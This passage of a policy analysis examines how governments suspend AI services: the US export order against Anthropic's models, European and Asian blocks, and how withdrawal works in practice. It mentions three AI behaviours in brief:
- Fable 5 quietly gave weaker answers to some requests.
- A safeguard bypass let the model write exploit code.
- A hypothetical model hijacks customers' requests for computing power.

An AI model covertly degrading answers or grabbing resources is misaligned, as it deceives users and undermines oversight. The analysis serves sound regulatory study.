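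Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. The House would have had less reason to pass it if BIS already had this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. If enough answers amount to a copy, access could arguably count as a release. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that computers run. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with a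 lot of work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison is most relevant to foreign nationals inside the United States, where the rule applies.

Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers might be the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain other items, and the items they control include equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. A working attack program that Fable 5 sent to Lyon could therefore be an export even if the model stayed in Virginia. This would be a good basis for an order to block dangerous answers. It is a much weaker basis for a ban on all use, because most people use Fable 5 for harmless work, and Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer.

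A court would probably have been more willing to uphold controls on foreign employees who handle the weights than controls on customers. Nearly all of the people affected were customers.

### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the models or their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some presidential sanctions.

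Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also said that each day without the model threatened its survival. A judge might have doubted that Legion depended so heavily on a model that had been on sale for three days.

The case would also have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies. A company generally can't win by showing that an export order was unreasonable, so it has to show that the agency had no power to issue the order or violated the Constitution.

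No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its case once it could use the model again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again, and another company can challenge it on the same grounds. That challenge may also end without a ruling, because a short shutdown is likely to be over before a court decides.

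### A grave flaw or a minor one

The government and Anthropic agree that the bypass worked. They disagree about how dangerous it was and about how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a flaw serious enough to make "a cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a summary of Politico's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest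 AI models*.

Anthropic says the bypass was narrow. With it, Fable 5 found a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 did not keep the demonstrated abilities from hackers, who could already get them from other models.

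These tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published the evidence behind its order. The tests do not measure whether a more skilled attacker could use a similar method to reach Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, which may also have worried officials. Anthropic says nobody had managed this with Fable 5, but it expects that someone will eventually find a method that works very broadly.

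At the July hearing, Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The safeguards could still have a gap in one place, but the centre's view makes it harder to accept the government's description of the launch as reckless.

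The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw also needs qualifying. Security experts told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that a fix would take weeks and that new flaws might still appear. Anthropic could not have repaired the model within the 90-minute deadline, so it could only have satisfied the officials that Friday by withdrawing it. Sacks is probably right that Anthropic refused to do so. But within 18 days the company had trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

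More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard being applied. It said that no developer can currently make a model immune to such bypasses, so no company could launch anything if one narrow flaw were enough to remove a model. Anthropic repeated that it still wanted the government to have a legal power to block dangerous models, with a fair and transparent process. Amodei had called for such a power only days earlier.

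### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, after several video meetings. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown joined other senior executives in the negotiations and met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Lutnick then relaxed the controls in two stages.

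| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person and destination | Licence needed for every foreign person and destination |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence still needed |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, because Mythos 5 went to government-approved organisations and Fable 5 was open to anyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government approved over 100 companies and federal agencies. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

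Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, but the government continued to have informal influence over access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to its remaining partners at home and abroad.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The company would look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release its current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

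Anthropic's own announcement was more detailed. The company said it would:

- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, before a broad release
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication
- set up teams for joint research and give the government a significant amount of computing power for testing
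- work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Some of these promises required little change from Anthropic, which had already been letting the government test models for nearly two years. The promises about future models matter more. The officials had originally asked Anthropic to fix or remove Fable 5, and they ended up with a say in how the company would test and release its next models.

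The arrangement resembles the binding commitments that the European Commission can accept, but it has no statutory basis. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Because "circumstances" could mean almost anything, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose the models again.

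Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the restored model was slightly less useful to some customers than before.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic has not published an estimate of its lost sales, but they were probably modest compared with the size of the company. Its other models stayed available, so customers could return to Opus 4.8 or whatever they had been using the week before. Few customers could have built much on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's reported revenue rate rose over the same months, although it might have risen faster with its best model on sale.

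Anthropic lost three weeks of a new product's growth, but its existing business was largely intact. The shutdown would have cost the company far more a year later, once customers had tuned their products to the model, as Larkfield's customers had done with L4.

The threat to Anthropic's planned stock market listing may have been more serious. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had filed confidentially for the listing shortly before the order. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing, as could the risk that the government might switch off the company's models at any time. Investors would have to price in that risk even if the first shutdown had cost nothing.

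The order also harmed others. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was holding back legitimate defensive work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described uncertainty among allied countries that had also lost access to the models. The order could undermine the government's programme to promote American AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the abrupt removal showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. These problems gave the administration reasons to settle quickly, too.

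### Speed and leverage

The government forced a worldwide shutdown about a day after Amazon's first call. It did not hold a hearing, publish its evidence or ask a judge. The European Commission would normally have to hear a provider before issuing an order.

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order almost as fast, but with a time limit and a right to a hearing. Under the letter, Anthropic had no deadline to wait for and no published test to pass, so its best option was to find out what the officials wanted and offer it. It had good reasons not to sue, since a ruling might have taken longer than the negotiations and a lawsuit could have soured them.

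At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler presented the episode as a lesson for other developers, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's order of 2 June. Testing under that order is voluntary, but with the Anthropic letter as a precedent, a company might reasonably doubt that it can refuse.

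OpenAI's behaviour partly supports this. On 26 June, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without any public sign of an export order. It may have wanted to avoid being forced to take models offline, as Anthropic was. But it might have cooperated anyway, because the June order had already set out this kind of arrangement and OpenAI was preparing its own stock market listing. It agreed reluctantly, saying that such reviews were not sustainable.

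### Why the case says little about punishing breaches

The letter imposed a new duty on Anthropic from that evening onwards and did not penalise anything the company had done before. It was therefore not a sanction for noncompliance, which requires a broken rule. The government did not accuse Anthropic of missing a test, hiding an incident or breaking its own safety framework. Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and had published its safeguards with a warning that some bypasses would get through.

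Other developers could therefore learn only part of what they normally would from a sanction. They saw that the government could act within a day and that it was wise to answer officials' calls, but the government never published a threshold, so they could not tell which flaws would lead to an order. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

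Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon makes the case even harder to interpret. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", which stops contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the US military. Just Security dates the designation to February, while Wingrove and Metz date it to March. Anthropic challenged it in federal courts in Washington and California, and both cases were still open in June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious" and thinks the export order had a more plausible legal basis.

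The designation removes Anthropic from part of the government's supply chain but leaves its models on sale to everyone else. The export order, which had nothing to do with military contracts, cut off public access. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still connected the two, writing after the export order that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to remove the company.

Critics therefore suspected that the order was further retaliation. Besides Hegseth's remark, they could point to reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Some officials also spoke about the company in personal terms, with one telling Axios, "They screwed us."

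Several facts count against this theory. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own large investors, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute was still unresolved. Officials who wanted to destroy the company could have kept its best models offline for much longer. More likely, a real flaw alarmed them and they had little patience with a company they already distrusted. That distrust may explain why Anthropic received a letter threatening criminal penalties while OpenAI received a request.

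## How have other governments suspended or blocked AI services?

Other governments have mostly relied on privacy and content laws, which let them stop an AI service without judging how dangerous the underlying model is. Seven countries did this between 2023 and early 2026. In six of the eight cases below, the government relented within about ten weeks, after the company made changes or promised to.

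| Country and target | Legal basis | What stopped | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU privacy law | The service in Italy | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | OpenAI met the conditions for its return |
| Brazil, Meta | Privacy law | Training AI on Brazilians' posts | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | The regulator accepted a compliance plan |
| Ireland, X | Privacy law | Training Grok on some EU users' posts | Since 8 August 2024 | X made its promise permanent |
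| Italy, DeepSeek | EU privacy law | Use of personal data from people in Italy | Since 30 January 2025 | No announced return |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Privacy law | New downloads of the app | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek changed how it handled data |
| Indonesia, Grok | Rules on online content | Access to Grok | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Conditional return after written promises |
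| Malaysia, Grok | Communications law | Access to Grok | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Return after new safeguards |
| Philippines, Grok | Cybercrime and child protection laws | Access to Grok | About a week in January 2026 | xAI promised to remove the image tool |

### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. He used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), besides the leak, he was concerned that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although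 OpenAI intended it for people over 13.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order only required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked the whole country. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when an order about foreigners led it to cut off everyone. OpenAI, by contrast, could sort users by location, so its customers outside Italy kept their access.

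OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its executives joined a video call two days later. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban suspended. In brief, it had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
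- let people object to this use, and correct or erase false information about them
- stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- make users in Italy state their age, and turn away those who said they were under 18.

The other two requirements had later deadlines. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) press release, OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the web, and until 30 September to introduce a system that verified ages.

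OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The order also changed the product in many other countries. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had made some of the new information available outside Europe, and Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) mentions a new form that let people throughout the EU object to the use of their data for training.

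These changes took fairly little work, however. OpenAI had to write notices, build forms and rethink its legal argument, but it did not have to retrain a model. The Garante left the hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on data about people who had never agreed to it, for its investigation. OpenAI also had a reason outside Italy to settle quickly. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had set up a task force on the case, so other countries might have copied the ban.

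The Garante had less success with the information campaign, which was not a condition for ChatGPT's return. It later accused OpenAI of not carrying out the campaign as ordered. By then the Garante had lifted the ban, its best means of pressure. It could have banned the service again, but it would have been hard to justify cutting off millions of users because of missing advertisements.

### What the courts did with the fine

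The Garante eventually fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It issued the order on 2 November 2024, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) covered the 20 December announcement. The Garante found that OpenAI trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told users too little, had no age verification, failed to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante and did not run the earlier campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period in question.

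OpenAI went to court, which automatically suspended the new campaign. In March 2025, a judge also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI gave a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine and the campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for conduct that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. Colla ruled that because the Garante had not yet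 made a final decision, it should then have sent the case to Ireland.

The Garante had sent Ireland the file on continuing breaches and kept the file on those it considered finished. Colla rejected this division because a court would have to examine the breaches before deciding which regulator could investigate them, when it should decide that first. She also noted that other European regulators had handed over their files on OpenAI.

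It is unclear who can now punish the alleged breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, expects the Irish regulator to deal with them. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If Ireland has no such power, a company could launch a product from abroad, break the rules, then open an office and escape punishment for its earlier conduct. Colla clearly assumed that Ireland could take over but did not explain how, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU.

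Even if Ireland has the power, it may not use it soon. In 2025, the privacy group noyb claimed that the Irish regulator had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies, as quoted in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante could also appeal. As of March 2026, it had not decided whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and it does not appear to have announced an appeal since.

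OpenAI made changes within 29 days of the block. The Garante took 19 months from the block to decide on a fine, and three years after the block it had collected nothing. But the courts tested only the fine, because OpenAI obeyed the block instead of challenging it. The fine also failed because it came too late, which the Garante would have avoided if it had finished its investigation nine months earlier.

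Regulators can't always investigate that quickly, though. In this situation, the GDPR makes it easier to issue an emergency order than a fine. Article 66 lets any national regulator take urgent provisional measures lasting up to three months on its own territory, even if the company's main regulator is elsewhere. In an emergency, the Garante could probably still suspend ChatGPT in Italy, although on Colla's reasoning it could not fine OpenAI.

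### Two responses to DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) press release. The same day, the Garante banned them from processing the data of people in Italy.

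Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the same power against DeepSeek as against OpenAI, but its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the ban "definitive" rather than provisional. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the web version still worked and Italians were using it, which is why the Garante considered EU law applicable.

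OpenAI asked the Garante for a meeting within four days of its ban. DeepSeek disputed that the Garante had any authority over it, which left little to negotiate. The Garante does not appear to have lifted the DeepSeek order. DeepSeek cooperated with Italy's competition authority, however, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false.

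South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder approach. In February 2025, it recommended that DeepSeek pause new downloads while it fixed its privacy problems, and DeepSeek agreed. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. This included users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts in April, revised its privacy policy and returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

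South Korea's recommendation therefore achieved more than Italy's ban. This may be due more to DeepSeek's attitude than to the regulators' methods, since the company had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. But the commission had also given DeepSeek a clear way to return to the market.

### Training on users' posts in Brazil and Ireland

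In mid-2024, regulators in Brazil and Ireland acted against the training of models rather than their use. A developer can't easily remove someone's posts from a model once it has been trained on them, so a regulator that waits until its investigation ends may be too late to protect much of the data.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, used a "preventive measure" under the country's privacy law to suspend a change to Meta's privacy policy in Brazil. The change allowed Meta to train AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The ANPD found that Meta had informed users poorly, made it hard to object and failed to protect children's data. Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, or about €8,000, for each day it disobeyed.

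Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, and the ANPD refused but gave it a few more days to comply. Meta also switched off some existing AI features in Brazil, such as a tool for making stickers. This was partly a precaution, but it also reminded Brazilians what they were losing because of the dispute. On 30 August, the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' data for the time being. Meta could then train on the posts of adults who did not object. The daily fine was small for a company of Meta's size, so Meta presumably complied because it wanted to keep launching AI products in Brazil.

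Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU. In July 2024, X users discovered a setting, switched on by default, that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts. In August, the commission asked Ireland's High Court to order X to stop the training. This was the commission's first use of Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which allows such a request when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights.

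Two days later, X promised the court that it would stop using posts collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the promise permanent, and the judge closed the case without a ruling. The commission had got what it asked for within a month, but the promise covered less than three months of posts. In April 2025 the commission opened a new inquiry into how X was training Grok.

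### The national blocks on Grok

Grok caused a much larger dispute around the end of 2025, when X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines did so later that week.

These governments had internet providers cut off access to Grok under laws that let officials block unlawful content, so they did not need its developer, xAI, to cooperate. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices that month and was unhappy with their replies, which relied mainly on users to report abusive images.

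xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The three countries restored access between 21 January and 1 February. Indonesia did so on condition that X kept its written promises, and it threatened to block Grok again if it found new violations.

It is hard to know how much the blocks contributed to these changes, because investigators in Britain, California and the EU were also pressing xAI, and the company introduced its first limits before any country had blocked Grok. The new safeguards were also incomplete. In early February, after all three blocks had ended, reporters testing Grok could still get it to produce some sexualised images of people, even when they told it those people had not consented.

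### The EU's investigation and its ban

The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026, about two weeks after the first blocks. It has still not reached a decision, and it has been slow in other cases under that law.

The Commission appears to have a good case. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A final decision would also establish whether X had broken the law, which the Asian blocks did not do. But a two-week block can protect people while the images are spreading, whereas a decision that comes a year later can only help in future cases.

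Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the Digital Services Act applies to sexual deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms. The act is therefore of little use when someone makes an image with a separate app and sends it privately to a classmate.

EU legislators therefore banned the tools themselves. According to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May, and it has applied since 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act. It prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) explains that the ban also covers services without sufficient protection against such misuse. A general chatbot like Grok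 can therefore fall under the ban even if its developer never intended it to create such images.

National regulators and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office would handle Grok, because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times (2026). That is more than twice the limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Larkfield could therefore be fined up to €280 million for an assistant that makes fake nude images of people.

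The ban had little visible effect on its first day. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "nudify" websites in the EU were still online. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, more than a year after the deadline. The Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. These companies may be easier to reach than the apps' makers, many of whom operate from abroad.

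Regulators could sometimes act without the new ban. In 2025, the Garante provisionally barred the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, a nudify app, from processing personal data (Garante, 2026). The new ban should make such cases simpler, since a regulator can object to what the tool does without building a case about how its maker handles personal data.

### Why a catastrophic risk would be harder to handle

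Most of these orders dealt with faults visible from outside the company. A regulator could open ChatGPT and find no age check, or open X and find the images. No official had to work out what a skilled criminal might do with a model. Larkfield's missing assessment would be harder to discover because it is a gap in the company's internal work, and any danger the assessment might reveal would be harder still to discover. Privacy law would help little, since L4 could handle personal data perfectly and still help someone attack a hospital.

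The companies also knew what they had to do to get back online. OpenAI could build a form for objections in a few days, and the Garante could check that it was there. But nobody knows how to prove that a model will never help with a cyberattack. If a regulator suspended L4 over this risk, it would have to choose an acceptable level of safety and find a way to test for it, and Larkfield could dispute both. The two sides might still reach a deal, as Anthropic and the US government did, but they would have less guidance than a list of seven requirements provides.

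The companies also had less to lose than Larkfield would. OpenAI said its revenue in Italy during the period covered by the fine was only around €800,000. Larkfield earns that much from L4's European customers in about half a day. OpenAI could afford to switch ChatGPT off in Italy for a month, and had little reason to fight the order in court. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked a chatbot that most people could replace with another. A regulator that suspended L4 across the EU would cut off businesses as well as consumers, and should expect much more resistance from Larkfield and its customers.

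### Suspension powers in China and South Korea

China and South Korea have written powers to stop or correct AI services into rules made specifically for AI.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If existing laws on cybersecurity and data provide no penalty for a violation of the measures, officials can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

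Chinese regulators rarely need to suspend a major service because they can stop it from launching. A provider whose service might influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Most known enforcement has therefore affected smaller products. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Local officials in Chongqing have also acted against websites that offered access to ChatGPT without an assessment. There appears to be no public case of the authorities suspending a leading Chinese developer's main model. The rules address some safety problems but also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so this enforcement record is a poor guide to how China would handle a model that could cause a catastrophe.

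South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. If the Ministry of Science and ICT finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. There is no public record of such an order so far. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as when people have died.

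Larkfield's position in South Korea would be the opposite of its position under the EU's AI Act. The Korean ministry can order it to carry out the skipped assessment, but can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which Larkfield takes in as revenue every three minutes.

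## Can a withdrawal order stop a model being used?

A withdrawal order can stop nearly all use of a model within hours if the model runs only on computers that the developer controls. If people have downloaded the model, no order can get every copy back. An order to take a model off the market leaves the developer free to use it inside the company, unless the law says otherwise.

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | How quickly | What remains |
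|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Hours | Use in countries that the order does not cover |
| Cloud platforms and other companies' products | The developer and the platform | Hours, if both cooperate | Copies on customers' own servers until they delete them |
| The computers of people who downloaded it | Each person with a copy | Never completely | Copies and modified versions |
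| Inside the developer | The developer | Hours | All internal use, unless the order covers it |

### Models on the developer's own servers

When a customer uses L4 over the internet, the customer's software sends a request and an access key to Larkfield's servers. The servers check the key, run the model and return an answer. Larkfield can refuse the key or take L4 off the servers, and either way the customer gets an error message. Larkfield still has the model's weights in storage, so it can restore the service later.

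The Claude shutdown shows how quickly a developer can cut off access to a model. By 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, requests to both models returned errors that pointed users to Opus 4.8, according to *Grounded*, a newsletter article. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time deciding how to respond.

Moving customers to an older model can take longer, because the developer needs enough computers running that model to handle the extra requests. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o flattered ChatGPT users too much, so OpenAI returned them to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

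The older model may also have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts the model down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

A regulator can open ordinary accounts and try to use L4, but this is a weak test because Larkfield could secretly use L4 to answer requests for L3. Customers can't easily see such switches. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier models, without telling the user. *Grounded* reports that Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After complaints, the company apologised and promised to tell users whenever it used a weaker model.

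The regulator could do better by saving L4's answers to several hundred questions before the order and comparing them with the answers "L3" gives afterwards. Server records showing which weights each machine has loaded would be stronger evidence. The Commission can now demand such records, but in May it still depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model.

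### Blocking one country

To withdraw L4 from the EU alone, Larkfield has to work out which customers are there. It can check internet addresses, but a user in Lyon can appear to be in Canada by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. A Paris software company may run its product on rented servers in Virginia, so its requests appear to come from the United States. Checking billing addresses would identify the company, but not an individual who gives a false one.

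Some people got around Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as the use of tools for evading blocks rose. Most businesses would probably obey a block on L4, because they need contracts and invoices, but a criminal could easily evade it.

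Criminals may not need to evade a European withdrawal order, because a gang in a country where L4 is still on sale can use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The order would protect Europeans much better against a fault that harms L4's own users, such as bad medical advice, than against attacks from abroad.

The American order had a wider effect because Anthropic is based in the United States and the order covered exports to every country. Other governments can usually keep a foreign developer out of their own markets, but the developer's home government has a much better chance of stopping the service everywhere.

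### Disabling only some functions

Larkfield can fully remove some functions. L4's web browser, for example, is a separate program on Larkfield's servers, and the engineers can disconnect it in minutes.

The unattended mode is harder to remove because customers can rebuild it. A customer can write a short program that keeps sending L4's answers back to the model with an instruction to continue, and connect the model to a browser on their own computer. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, such home-made agents become practical after a developer raises its hourly limit on each user's prompts. When people misuse the agents, the developer lowers the limit again for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. Larkfield might need a similar limit to make a ban on unattended work effective.

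Larkfield also can't simply delete L4's knowledge of how to break into a network, because no separate part of the model contains it. It can train L4 to refuse dangerous requests, but O'Brien and colleagues note that this steers the model away from dangerous answers without directly removing the ability. It can also filter requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A regulator can check that a browser has been removed by trying to use it, but to judge a filter it needs skilled testers who keep trying to get past it.

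### Models sold through other companies

Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry, or use it inside another company's product. These intermediaries did not noticeably slow the Claude shutdown. Bedrock, Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once, and sessions already in progress began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). Anthropic later restored Fable 5 on its own services first, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

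An order under Article 93 of the AI Act is addressed to the model's provider, so it would not directly bind a cloud platform that sells L4. Larkfield would need a contract that requires the platform to follow Larkfield's instructions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such terms for any partner that holds a model's weights. They also advise developers to exclude emergencies from their uptime guarantees, so that they are not pressured to restore a dangerous model.

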